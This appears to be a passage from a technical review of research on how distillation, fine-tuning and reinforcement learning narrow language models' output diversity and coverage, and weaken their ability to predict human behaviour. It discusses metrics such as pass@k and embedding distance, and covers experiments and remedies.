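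The stories show a similar mismatch between measures. Think's stories became more similar in meaning, and their Vendi score fell from 6.9 to 2.6, but a length-adjusted count of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. This suggests that Think tells much the same story in many different words, although some of the rise may only reflect less repetition within each story. The count also penalises that kind of repetition, which is common in base models at low temperatures.

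### Turning off the visible reasoning

Think writes a long reasoning trace before it answers and Instruct doesn't, so the trace might be making Think's answers uniform. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues gave Think an empty reasoning section that was already closed, which forced it to answer directly.

Outside the summarising tasks, spread hardly changed. The largest changes were a rise of 0.046 on the stories and a halving on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and by about 30 on HumanEval and the harder mathematics. Whatever made the answers alike was in the weights, so a user can't undo it by asking the model to skip its reasoning.

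The paper says that turning off reasoning restored diversity on no task, but its results for summaries contradict this. On TL;DR, the spread doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, or 92% of the base model's level. It also roughly doubled on the news summaries from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, and rose by 80% on XSum. But the summaries also got worse. A language model judge preferred Think's TL;DR summaries to the reference summaries 38% of the time with reasoning on, and only 12.5% of the time with it off. Some of the regained diversity probably comes from summaries being bad in different ways.

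### Removing errors and narrowing what is left

Think's answers are much better than the base model's, and part of the lost spread is mistakes it no longer makes. Karouzos and colleagues could separate the two effects on the six tasks whose answers a program can check.

On GSM8K, the embedding distance among all 16 answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in Think, a drop of 0.121. Among correct answers only, it fell from 0.135 to 0.050, a drop of 0.085. So about 70% of the drop remains when wrong answers are excluded, and the other 30% came from Think giving fewer wrong answers.

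The share of the loss that comes from narrowing among correct answers depends heavily on the task. Karouzos and colleagues report that it is 83% on IFEval, a test of following formatting instructions, 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, and less than 10% on HumanEval. For the final Think model alone, the shares implied by the paper's task averages are higher but in the same order: about 95% on IFEval, 70% in mathematics and 65% on MBPP.

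Some of this range comes from differences in what counts as correct. On IFEval, an answer passes if it meets requirements such as a word limit. Answers on almost any theme can do that, so removing failures removes little variety. In mathematics, an answer passes if the final result is right, so the remaining variety is in how the model writes up the solution.

The HumanEval figure is the least reliable. The base model's attempts were so rarely correct (1.6% under one scoring method in the paper and 18% under another) that there were few correct programs to compare. The measure can only be computed for prompts with at least two correct answers, so the base model's average also covers a different and probably easier set of problems than Think's average does.

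The study can't make this split for stories and contested topics, because no program can mark the answers. Quality also improved greatly on these tasks. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, preferred Think's stories to the base model's 97% of the time and its PRISM answers 94% of the time. Base models often drift off the subject or fail to answer, and every such failure adds to their measured spread. Some of the 78% loss on PRISM must come from removing these failures, but we don't know how much. The study therefore can't show how much of the lost variety was worth keeping on the tasks where losing it would do the most harm.

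RL-Zero's 93% came with little improvement over the base model. Its checkpoints scored between 50% and 61% on GSM8K, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think, and the judge rated their stories about level with the base model's. A model that training has barely changed will keep its variety, so RL-Zero isn't good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce Think's accuracy without the narrowing.

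An RL-Zero model with longer training on code solved 66.5% of HumanEval problems at the first attempt. Its overall embedding distance was 0.439, higher than the base model's 0.411, so that measure showed no loss of diversity. But when measured with an embedding model built for code, the distance among its correct programs was 0.124, almost the same as Think's 0.126 and below the base model's 0.168. The RL-Zero model had no teacher, so at least on this task, correct answers became about as uniform without distillation as with it.

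Because of this loss, users gain less from sampling the model repeatedly. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy from 56% to 80%. It raised Think's only from 93.0% to 93.4%, though Think was already more accurate with one answer than the base model was with 16.

### What the lineages cannot separate

Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who value variety to avoid fine-tuning on one or two teachers. The advice is plausible, but their comparison doesn't isolate the number of teachers. Think and Instruct also differ in their prompts, preference pairs and starting point, and in whether their examples include reasoning traces. Instruct's higher spread after fine-tuning could come from any of these differences, or from retraining a model that had already narrowed.

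It could also come from a drop in quality, since weaker answers tend to vary more. After fine-tuning, 73% of Instruct's answers on GSM8K were right, compared with 92% of Think's. The judge preferred Instruct's CNN and *Daily Mail* summaries to the reference summaries only 20% of the time, compared with 97% for Think's. Think also didn't lose more variety than Instruct on every benchmark. On IFEval and WildBench, Instruct's answers were less varied than Think's after fine-tuning.

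The three stages also affect one another. *Olmo 3* reports that reinforcement learning helped more after DPO than directly after fine-tuning, so a stage may have a different effect in a different sequence. Six of the benchmarks also share 7% to 30% of their text with the post-training data. Karouzos and colleagues found the same patterns on the uncontaminated tasks, so the overlap probably matters less.

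### Uniform form and uniform answers

In *Beyond Compression*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured differences in how mathematical solutions are written separately from differences in the results they reach. They trained their own students on competition mathematics, using DeepSeek-R1 traces for two Qwen3 base models and a mixture of those traces and shorter solutions for DeepSeek-Math-7B. They also tested the developers' own finished models. Each model answered each of 100 competition problems 48 times.

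The table gives the number of different final answers per problem, the share of samples that gave the most common answer, and the embedding distance between whole responses.

| | Different answers | Most common answer | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B base | 26.3 | 20% | 0.31 |
| After trace distillation | 8.4 | 37% | 0.12 |
| Developer's finished model | 2.3 | 70% | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B base | 14.0 | 7% | 0.74 |
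| After trace distillation | 28.6 | 11% | 0.26 |
| Developer's finished model | 9.8 | 11% | 0.22 |

Trace distillation made the form of the solutions more uniform in both families and their lengths much more regular. The Qwen3 student gave fewer different final answers than its base model, and so did an 8-billion-parameter version, where the number fell from 27.1 to 6.5. The DeepSeek-Math student, however, gave twice as many different answers as its base model.

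Each problem has one correct answer, so when a model goes from 26 different answers to 8, most of the answers it loses are wrong. The Qwen3 students solved more of the hard problems than their base models did, even with hundreds of attempts each. So a student can sound much more uniform than its base model and still be able to solve more problems.

Much of DeepSeek-Math's rise to 28.6 probably came from the student learning to state an answer, though Li and colleagues suggest that the mixed training data gave it additional ways to solve a problem. The base model gave 14 different answers on average, so if all 48 samples had contained an answer, the most common one would have made up at least 7.1% of them. It made up 7.4%. Either the base model spread its samples almost perfectly evenly over its answers to nearly every problem, or many samples had no final answer to count. The second is far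 more likely, since base models often don't finish in the expected format.

The finished Qwen3 models are the narrowest in the table. Their developers used trace distillation followed by on-policy distillation. The theory predicts that on-policy distillation narrows a model further because it minimises reverse KL. But the developers used different data from Li and colleagues, so this comparison doesn't establish that on-policy distillation caused the extra narrowing.

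### Whether a student reasons like its teacher

A narrower student could have moved towards its teacher or settled on a few of its base model's own habits. The evidence on wording suggests that it moved towards its teacher. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) tracks how often models write "Wait", which many reasoning models use when they stop to check a step. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student uses it more than 300 times as often as the Qwen base model it came from. Fine-tuning OLMo 2 on ordinary assistant answers nearly eliminated the word, which its base model used occasionally. A version of DeepSeek-Math trained by reinforcement learning, with no reasoning traces to copy, did not start using it.

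*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) traces sentences in the responses of three distilled models by calculating how likely each one is under the teacher, the original student and the distilled student. A sentence that is much more likely under the teacher than under the original student probably came from the teacher. If a sentence is about equally likely under those two but has a different likelihood under the distilled student, usually a much higher one, then distillation has amplified something that both already had. On average, these two kinds made up more than 70% of the sentences at each position in a response. Sentences from the teacher were most common near the start, where the model analyses the question and plans.

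So distillation both adds new behaviors to the student and strengthens some that it already had. The share of amplified sentences is probably an overestimate, because the text came from the distilled student, and any model tends to assign higher probability to its own samples than other models do. Amplification also wasn't always useful. In the smaller students, amplified sentences were more common in wrong responses than in right ones.

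Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReJump*, compared the structure of reasoning traces and ignored their wording. They used a language model to convert each trace into a tree of partial solutions and a record of the moves between them, such as calculating a new step, checking an old one or going back to try something else. Tree similarity is based on how many nodes one would have to add or delete to turn one tree into another. Jump similarity compares how often one kind of move follows another. On both scales, 1 means identical.

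They compared two of DeepSeek's students with R1, the teacher, and with the corresponding Qwen2.5 models on a set of mathematics problems and the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24.

| | Tree: Qwen2.5 | Tree: R1 | Jump: Qwen2.5 | Jump: R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B student, mathematics | 0.724 | 0.728 | 0.777 | 0.878 |
| 14B student, Game of 24 | 0.354 | 0.426 | 0.852 | 0.905 |
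| 32B student, mathematics | 0.745 | 0.716 | 0.790 | 0.879 |
| 32B student, Game of 24 | 0.294 | 0.435 | 0.834 | 0.893 |

The students are closer to the teacher in seven of the eight comparisons. The evidence is strong for the pattern of moves but weak for how the students break down a mathematics problem, where one difference is 0.004 and the Qwen model is closer in another comparison. People who checked the extracted trees judged only about 80% of them correct, so differences that small mean little. The students had learned to check and backtrack like R1, but often a smaller share of the solutions they tried in a trace was correct than in the Qwen models' traces. This way of searching helped in the Game of 24, where trying many combinations is useful, but could hurt in mathematics.

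A student can copy its teacher's reasoning steps without learning to judge when they are needed. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares R1, its six students and six ordinary instruction-tuned models on arithmetic, logic and common-sense problems with known human response times. R1 wrote longer traces on the problems that took people longer, with a correlation of 0.64. For the students the correlation was 0.34, lower than the 0.53 for the instruction-tuned models.

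The students closely matched R1's overall distribution of trace lengths, but their effort on individual problems correlated with R1's at only 0.32, compared with 0.39 for the instruction-tuned models. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The students also used about 2.4 times as many tokens per correct answer as the instruction-tuned models. Hu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on traces transfers the length of the teacher's reasoning but not the policy behind it.

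The paper describes the instruction-tuned models as the students before distillation, but only one of the six is. The other five are siblings of the students that went through different post-training. The low correlation with R1 doesn't depend on that comparison, and it fits the ReJump results well enough, since a student can backtrack as often as its teacher but on the wrong problems.

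## Training experiments on what causes narrowing and what reverses it

Researchers who train their own models can change one part of the training process at a time, though usually with smaller models and less data. Most of them measure narrowing by how much a model's results improve with repeated attempts at the same problem.

### Pass@k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over a set of problems. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Since p is unknown, researchers sample n attempts, count the c correct ones and calculate

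1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all groups of k attempts that contain no correct answer. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and it can rise while pass@k falls. For example, this could happen if training made a model solve one problem almost every time and another almost never.

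| | Success rate, problem 1 | Success rate, problem 2 | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 30% | 30% | 99.7% |
| After training | 95% | 1% | 48% | 57% |

Researchers call this coverage shrinkage. Pass@k doesn't measure variety directly, since a model that solves every problem the same way every time scores 100% for any k. It is also a poor measure on multiple-choice tests, where random guessing among four options gives a pass@16 of 99%.

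### Choices that the training text does not explain

Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, attribute much of the shrinkage to what they call forks in the road, points where a solution could continue in several ways and the text so far gives no basis for choosing among them. For example, a proof might begin by drawing a particular line through a triangle because its author had already tried four others, but a model trained on the proof gets no information about those attempts.

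Nguyen and colleagues' main test is an arithmetic puzzle. The prompt lists about 20 equations in shuffled order, such as b = v + 16 and m = b + 3. The equations form two chains that start from the same variable, and the question asks for the value at the end of one chain. In the forward training data, solutions start from the shared variable, so the first step requires choosing a chain. A solver could find the right chain by tracing back from the target, but the written solution omits that search. In the reverse training data, solutions start from the target and substitute backwards, which involves no choice. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned two small base models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and EvoLM-1B, on 6,400 examples of each kind for up to 16 passes.

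With reverse solutions, both models quickly reached near-perfect pass@k at every k and stayed there. With forward solutions, pass@1 kept improving, but pass@k at larger k rose at first and then fell, with the biggest drops at the largest k.

Meanwhile, the models became much more confident in their first step, and by the end of training they gave it a high probability whether it was right or wrong. This is enough to reduce coverage. A model that picks a chain at random each time is right half the time on the first attempt and almost always right at least once in eight. If it instead settles on one chain per problem, without choosing more accurately, it is still right half the time on the first attempt, but more attempts don't help.

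Shuffling the equations could make a model switch chains even though it doesn't change the mathematics, so the model was probably relying on irrelevant cues such as the order of the list. The timing also fits memorisation, which is more likely when a model trains repeatedly on a file with one solution per prompt.

Working backwards changes more than the choice of chain, so Nguyen and colleagues added a control. They kept the forward solutions but began each with a line that listed the variables the target depends on and named the right chain. Coverage no longer fell. Between one training pass and sixteen, EvoLM-1B's pass@1 rose from 32% to 80% and its pass@32 rose from 94% to 100%. Coverage had therefore fallen because the original solutions gave no reason for their choice of chain, rather than because they worked forwards.

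They also ran reinforcement learning on models after one pass of fine-tuning. Coverage shrank in the models trained on forward solutions but not in those trained on reverse ones. Forks can therefore narrow a model even when no teacher is involved, so distillation may not cause every change seen in a distilled model.

### The same mix in two arrangements

The puzzle has only one right chain, but many real problems have several good methods. Nguyen and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on school word problems from GSM8K, with half the solutions written in ordinary prose and half as Python programs. One dataset had a single solution for each problem, in either prose or code, while the other had both for every problem.

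When models were trained on one solution per problem, pass@1 rose throughout training, but pass@k at large k rose and then fell sharply. When they were trained on both a code and a prose solution for every problem, pass@k at large k fell only slightly. The models trained on single solutions increasingly used code for some test problems and prose for others, while those trained on both kept a more even split within each problem. A 7-billion-parameter Olmo model behaved the same way.

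The training objective explains the difference. If a problem appears only with a Python solution, the objective favours certainty about Python. If it appears with both kinds of solution, the objective favours an even split. So a dataset can be varied overall and still train a student to answer each question in only one way. A developer who wants breadth needs several different solutions to the same problem, rather than many problems with one solution each.

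Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, found much the same in Countdown, a version of the Game of 24 with other targets. Some of their training solutions used depth-first search, which follows one sequence of steps as far as it goes before backing up. The others used breadth-first search, which compares all the options at one step before going further. On many test problems, the trained models used one type of search for nearly every attempt. Balancing the two types in the training data made this tendency less extreme but didn't improve pass@k.

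### Labelling the teachers

Wu and colleagues propose a remedy called mode-conditioning, which gives each kind of solution its own label in the prompt during training and divides attempts equally between the labels when the model is used. A variant trains a separate model on each kind of solution.

Suppose one method solves a given problem in 40% of attempts and the other never does, and nobody knows in advance which is which. With eight attempts:

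| | Chance of solving the problem |
|---|---|
| Four attempts with each method | 87% |
| A random choice of method on each attempt | 83% |
| A model that uses one method 95% of the time, the right one for half of problems | 56% |

Dividing the attempts exactly equally among the methods improves little on picking a method at random with equal probability for each attempt. Most of the benefit comes from reversing the model's reliance on one method.

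In Countdown, mode-conditioning raised pass@1024 by up to 8%, and by up to 20% on problems chosen because one of the two searches almost always fails. As a control, Wu and colleagues split the training data into two groups at random, which sometimes helped too, but not as much.

In their experiments most relevant to heavy distillation, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 base models on mathematics solutions from two teachers, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. Students trained on a mix of both teachers' solutions did no better than those trained on the better teacher's alone, and sometimes did worse. With a label for each teacher and equal numbers of attempts, the students did better, by up to 10% for the smallest Qwen model and 15% for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2.

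They repeated this with long reasoning traces from R1 and QwQ-32B, the two teachers used for Olmo 3's Think model. On AIME 2025, the mode-conditioned student needed 256 attempts to match what the student trained on the ordinary mixture achieved in 1,024, and it also reached a higher best score.

This complicates the advice from Karouzos and colleagues to avoid fine-tuning on only one or two teachers. A second teacher may not broaden a student much if the student learns to imitate one teacher on some problems and the other on the rest. When Wu and colleagues grouped training examples by the change each would make to the model's weights, the groups matched the true teachers with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 98.7%. The same grouping method improved pass@k by up to 10% on a mathematics dataset with no known labels.

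Mode-conditioning has to be built in during training, so it prevents a loss of coverage but can't repair a finished model. The experiments also test only whether students solve more problems. A student trained with two labels might reproduce two teachers well and still have lost the ability to imitate most of the writers its base model could.

### A teacher that has seen the answer

In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher is a second copy of the student model. The student generates several answers to a question, and a program picks a correct one at random as a demonstration. The teacher then scores each of the student's answers token by token, with the demonstration in its context. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) compares this method with reinforcement learning on four sets of science questions.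 The table gives the averages.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, reinforcement learning | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% |

Self-distillation gives better first attempts than reinforcement learning, but further attempts improve its results much less. However, the questions are multiple-choice, so a model that varies its answers will sometimes pick the right one by luck, which may explain some of reinforcement learning's advantage at 16 attempts. The pattern also has exceptions, such as materials science, where the self-distilled Olmo model did better on both measures.

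A second experiment avoids the guessing problem. Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to find paths through graphs made of several chains, each with its own theme, such as birds or fruit. They counted the themes that appeared in 64 attempts to measure how many kinds of route the model tried. The self-distilled model was often right on the first attempt, but it tried the fewest kinds of route and gained little from more attempts. It failed almost completely on altered graphs with fewer valid paths. Reinforcement learning with an extra reward for variety preserved the most kinds of route.

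The paper derives a reason for the difference. In reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. Two correct answers earn the same reward, so if one was twice as likely as the other before training, it should still be twice as likely afterwards. For self-distillation, the optimal policy is

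π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( E[i(y; d)] / (1 + β) ), with i(y; d) = log( π₀(y | d) / π₀(y) )

Here π₀ is the original model, y is an answer, d is the demonstration and β sets the strength of the penalty. The pointwise conditional mutual information, i(y; d), is the log of how many times more likely y becomes when the model is given d. The expectation E averages over demonstrations. Common kinds of solution tend to become more common, because they appear more often as demonstrations and a demonstration mostly raises the probability of answers that resemble it.

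Suppose a model uses two correct methods, A 67% of the time and B 33%, and demonstrations appear in the same proportions. The teacher gives A a probability of 95% after reading a demonstration of A, and 10% after reading one of B. With no penalty, the optimal student uses A 77% of the time. In the next round, more of the demonstrations use A, which pushes A's share up again.

This result depends on reverse KL divergence, which makes the student match a geometric average of the teacher's probabilities. Forward KL would make it match the ordinary average, which is still 67% in this example, so the student wouldn't narrow.

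Two attempts to fix the narrowing failed. Averaging over three teachers, each with a different demonstration, left Qwen3-8B's pass@16 at 78.5%. Nicolicioiu and colleagues also took demonstrations from other trained models, in sets that ranged from uniform to varied, but the students ended up with little variety in every case. The formula doesn't fully explain this second failure, because A's share in the example above would fall to 59% if demonstrations of A and B were equally common. Something else must also narrow these models, perhaps the teacher's bias toward familiar routes or training stopping short of the optimum.

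They also found that, on the science questions, the self-distilled models had higher entropy per token than those trained by reinforcement learning, but lower pass@16. A model can vary its wording and still follow the same plan each time, so the entropy rules for the training objective don't directly predict coverage.

### Correcting only the part that went wrong

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, examined where the student diverges from the teacher during self-distillation. In wrong answers, the average divergence was larger in the valid reasoning before the first mistake than in the sentence containing the mistake. The training therefore penalised valid steps for differing from the demonstration.

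Their alternative, reflective on-policy self-distillation (ROSD), has the model compare each wrong answer with a correct one, write a short note on what to fix, and quote the sentence where the error starts. The teacher receives only the note, and training applies only to the text from that sentence onwards.

The table gives the averages for Qwen3-4B over five tasks. Self-BLEU-4 measures the overlap in wording between answers to the same prompt, so a lower score means more varied answers. Distinct-2 is the share of word pairs that are unique, so a higher score means more varied wording.

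| | Accuracy | Self-BLEU-4 | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.3% | 88.7 | 13.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 69.9% | 91.7 | 12.0 |
| Ordinary self-distillation | 67.0% | 93.7 | 11.0 |
| ROSD | 72.8% | 92.6 | 12.9 |

ROSD is more accurate than ordinary self-distillation and loses less variety. It avoids about 70% of the loss measured by Distinct-2, but only about 20% of the loss measured by Self-BLEU-4, and reinforcement learning preserves more variety by the latter measure. On biology, ROSD's answers still became nearly identical in wording, with Self-BLEU-4 rising from 80.8 before training to 98.6 after.

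Both parts of the method contribute. Accuracy dropped to 67.6% when the teacher read the full solution instead of the note, and to 69.7% when training covered the whole answer. But Zhao and colleagues measured variety only in wording, not in meaning, and did not report pass@k. They also measured it at the end of training, after ordinary self-distillation had collapsed on two of the five tasks, and that collapse may account for part of ROSD's advantage.

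### Soft labels during pretraining

Distillation can also broaden a model. In *Distilled Pretraining*, Goyal, Lopez-Paz and Ahuja (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models from scratch on 125 billion tokens of ordinary text. Some learned only from the text, and others also learned to match the next-token probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B, a base model. Both kinds had similar pass@1 on GSM8K, but pass@16 was 27% for the distilled kind and 23% for the other. The distilled kind's pass@16 matched that of a model trained without a teacher on twice as much text.

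Soft labels help most where text can continue in several ways. After "I work at", a document contains only one continuation, while the teacher gives probabilities for hospitals, gyms and restaurants. The theory predicts the wider spread when the teacher is broad, the loss is forward KL and no filter is used.

The same soft labels can hurt when only one continuation is right. If a passage states that Maria works at a gym, a later question about her workplace has one answer, which the student has to copy from the passage. Training on the original text sets the target probability of that answer to 1. An imperfect teacher puts some probability on other words, which adds noise. Goyal and colleagues argue that this weakens induction heads, the circuits in a model that find an earlier pattern in the prompt and copy what followed it.

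To test this, they trained an 8-billion-parameter teacher on a trillion tokens and trained students on up to the same trillion. Distilled students used the prompt better than ordinary students when they had seen less text than the teacher, but this advantage shrank as their training data grew. At a trillion tokens, they were worse than ordinary students at finding facts buried in long passages and at answering from a passage that contradicted common knowledge. Distillation still generally helped on standard language tasks.

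This may also make the model harder to steer, because prompting with examples relies on the same ability to use context. Distillation could make a model's outputs more varied while making it worse at following its prompt.

The gain in pass@16 is less certain than the harm to copying, because the teacher had trained on much more text than the students and some of the benefit may have come from that additional data. Lu and Liu (2026) partly tested this in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* by pairing a 1.7-billion-parameter student with 24 teachers of different sizes and amounts of training. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average penalty. Even a teacher of the same size as the student, trained on the same amount of text from the same source, improved the student's perplexity by 1.0% on that kind of text and by an average of 3.5% on 11 other collections, including legal judgments,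 news and computer code. So distillation can make a student better at predicting unfamiliar writing even when the teacher has no advantage in data.

Lu and Liu chose the best of six weightings between text and teacher for each type of test, which probably inflates small gains. The weakest teachers made the student worse, and the largest teacher helped less after 300 billion tokens of training than after 100 billion. Lu and Liu didn't measure pass@k or directly test copying from the prompt, so their study isn't a full replication of either half of Goyal and colleagues' trade-off.

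These results show that learning from a teacher doesn't by itself make a model narrow. They don't carry over directly to the heavy distillation of reasoning models, which mostly relies on filtered samples from post-trained teachers.

### Whether breadth is erased or suppressed

A different prompt, a change in sampling or a little further training should bring back an ability that training has only suppressed, but a model has to learn an erased ability again.

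Nguyen and colleagues argue that fine-tuning suppresses a model's ability to reach some correct answers rather than removing it. They picked the first token at random from the eight most likely, then let the model continue as normal. Late in fine-tuning, when pass@k under normal sampling had declined, this recovered much of the lost coverage on GSM8K.

They say that the method works better than adding randomness with a higher temperature, and early in training it clearly does. After one pass, Qwen2.5-0.5B had a pass@16 of 81% with the varied first token and 72% at a temperature of 1.3. After eight passes, when there was more coverage to recover, the scores were 81% and 80%. The gap also narrowed for EvoLM-1B, to 59% and 58%. The models still had the coverage, but varying the first token doesn't seem to be a uniquely good way to recover it.

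The first word of the reasoning still has a large effect in DeepSeek's distilled students, whose training data mixed R1's long, self-checking traces with more direct answers from DeepSeek-V3. Starting with "Okay" tends to produce a long trace full of checks, and starting with "To" a short, direct one. Across several mathematics tests, changing only the opening altered accuracy by up to 20% and length by a factor of up to 5.8. A student can produce both styles but often uses the wrong one. The long style isn't always better. When asked for the capital of Greece, the 1.5-billion-parameter student answered Athens if its reasoning began with "The", but reasoned its way to Thessaloniki if it began with "Okay".

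Chung, Hsiao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Test-Time Scaling*, tried to restore variety to the same student's outputs with a small amount of training. Their method, ADAPT, tunes a small set of parameters on the first 512 tokens of solutions. Nine-tenths of these openings came from the student's base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and the rest from the student itself. With the final answer chosen by majority vote, the tuned student reached 80% accuracy in 32 attempts, while the original student needed 256.

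That eightfold reduction in attempts overstates the difference. At 16 attempts, the scores were 78.2% and 77.6%, and at 256 they were 81.0% and 80.8%. Both curves are nearly flat around 80%, so a small gain in accuracy looks like a large reduction in attempts. Chung and colleagues didn't measure variety. They also capped answers at 2,048 tokens, so training on the base model's openings may have helped simply by shortening the student's answers, which let more of them finish within the limit.

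Capability losses provide better evidence of suppression. Fine-tuning a model on another model's answers to everyday chat questions can sharply reduce its accuracy on hard mathematics, even when the teacher is stronger. Its scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests and on following instructions mostly hold up. A small amount of further training on chat answers that the student wrote before the damage usually restores most of the lost accuracy. Those answers are unrelated to the mathematics tests, so they can't have taught the skill again. But reinforcement learning doesn't reliably restore the lost accuracy, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model stayed somewhat impaired after training that had changed all of its weights.

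Attempts to recover variety in open-ended answers have been less successful. Turning off Think's visible reasoning barely changed how varied its answers were, except in summaries, and raising the temperature of text-davinci-002 made its output nonsensical before making it varied. Variety has mostly been recovered on problems with a right answer, where one good attempt is enough. To recover the full range of views on a contested question, a model has to give many different answers in sensible proportions.

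Olmo 3's Instruct model partly recovered after training on millions more examples, enough that it may have learned new ways of answering as well as revived old ones. An experiment could distinguish the two by fine-tuning a distilled student on a few hundred passages of varied human writing, then measuring how well it predicts text by kinds of writers not included in those passages.

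## Tests of how well models predict people

Embedding distance and pass@k measure a model's own answers. The simulator view concerns how well a model can continue someone else's text, which a model might do well even if its own answers are uniform. The direct test is to show the model a record of what a real person did and measure the probability it assigns to that person's next response.

### Scoring the prediction of one person

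In a typical word-recognition experiment, participants see strings of letters and press E for an English word or R for a non-word. One participant pressed R for "seaplane", which is a word. To test a model, researchers give it the instructions and the participant's earlier answers, then read off its probability for each key. The score is the negative log-likelihood, the same −log p penalty as in pretraining but counted only on the person's responses. If the model gave R a probability of 10%, the penalty is

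−ln 0.10 = 2.30

and if it gave R 30%, the penalty is 1.20. Lower is better.

To score well, a model has to predict how often people make mistakes, so being too confident in the correct answer can make its score worse. Suppose a fifth of participants reject "seaplane". A model that gives E, the correct response, a probability of 80% has an average penalty of 0.50, the lowest possible. A model that gives E 99% has an average penalty of 0.93, even though its answer is more accurate than the participants' answers.

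Early results on post-training were mixed. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) reported that models trained with RLHF were worse than their base models at predicting the next token of ordinary documents. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno et al., 2024) put 40 models through psychology experiments and reported that RLHF and larger model size made their behaviour more like people's. Both results can be true because *CogBench* tested the models as participants, and a model can act like a typical person but still be poor at predicting how people differ.

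### Psych-201

The largest test so far comes from Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of behavioural experiments. Each transcript holds one participant's whole session, and the collection includes 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. The experiments cover gambling, memory, moral dilemmas, economic games, logic problems and judgments about language.

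Binz and colleagues tested how well base and post-trained models from three families, Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3, predicted participants held out for testing. The base model predicted people better in almost every direct comparison. They report the drop in predictive performance after post-training as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The drop averaged 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images.

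These effects are small, since researchers usually call a d of 0.2 small and a d of 0.14 means that the average penalty rose by about a seventh of a standard deviation. But d may understate the practical loss, because people are hard for any model to predict, which makes the standard deviation large. The loss also appears in all three families and at nearly every model size, which is stronger evidence than the size of the effect.

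Binz and colleagues gave every model plain text, but this doesn't explain the result, because the instruction-tuned models did even worse in their own chat templates. However, the test uses a model's probabilities directly, so the reasoning models couldn't write out their reasoning about the participant before predicting. Doing so might change their score.

The loss has grown with each Qwen generation. For instruction-tuned models, the average d was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Qwen's base models got better at predicting people over the same period, so pretraining was adding this knowledge while post-training was removing more of it.

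The size of the loss also depends on the kind of experiment. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports average losses of 0.18 for language tasks, 0.12 for reasoning and 0.06 for economic games. Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct reasoning overwrites the shortcuts and biases a base model learned from human text, which fits the reasoning tasks well. For language tasks, they note that base models are trained to model human language, so any other objective is likely to move them away from it.

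### Whether the models are only overconfident

Post-training often makes a model more certain of its answers, and greater certainty alone can raise the penalty, as in the "seaplane" example. But greater certainty alone would not change the model's most likely response or how often it matches the participant's. In experiments with a fixed set of options, Binz and colleagues found that the post-trained models' top choice matched people's responses less often than the base models' did.

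So post-training had changed which response the models gave the highest probability in at least some cases, although sharpening may still account for part of the loss. Raising the temperature can't reverse such a change, because it never alters the order of the options.

### Which of the models were distilled

The average for reasoning models combines the effects of distillation and reinforcement learning, and the developers' training recipes make the two hard to separate. The Qwen team distilled larger Qwen3 models into the smaller ones and used its full reinforcement learning recipe only for the two largest. It didn't release base versions of those two, so any Qwen3 model compared with its own base is very likely distilled. Olmo 3's Think had both kinds of training. Meta released no Llama 3 reasoning models, so those built on Llama 3 come from other developers. DeepSeek, for example, trained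 its two distilled Llama models only by fine-tuning them on reasoning traces.

The instruction-tuned models also learned from teachers, so they can't serve as a control group for attributing the extra loss of 0.03 to trace distillation. Olmo 3's Instruct started from the Think checkpoint, and the original Qwen3 assistants use a single set of distilled weights to answer with or without visible reasoning.

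The timing of the Qwen results is more suggestive, because the loss more than tripled between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, the generation in which the Qwen team adopted this distillation recipe for its smaller models. But the team also introduced training for long reasoning in that generation, so the jump could have come from new content in the training data rather than from the use of a teacher.

### Describing the participant

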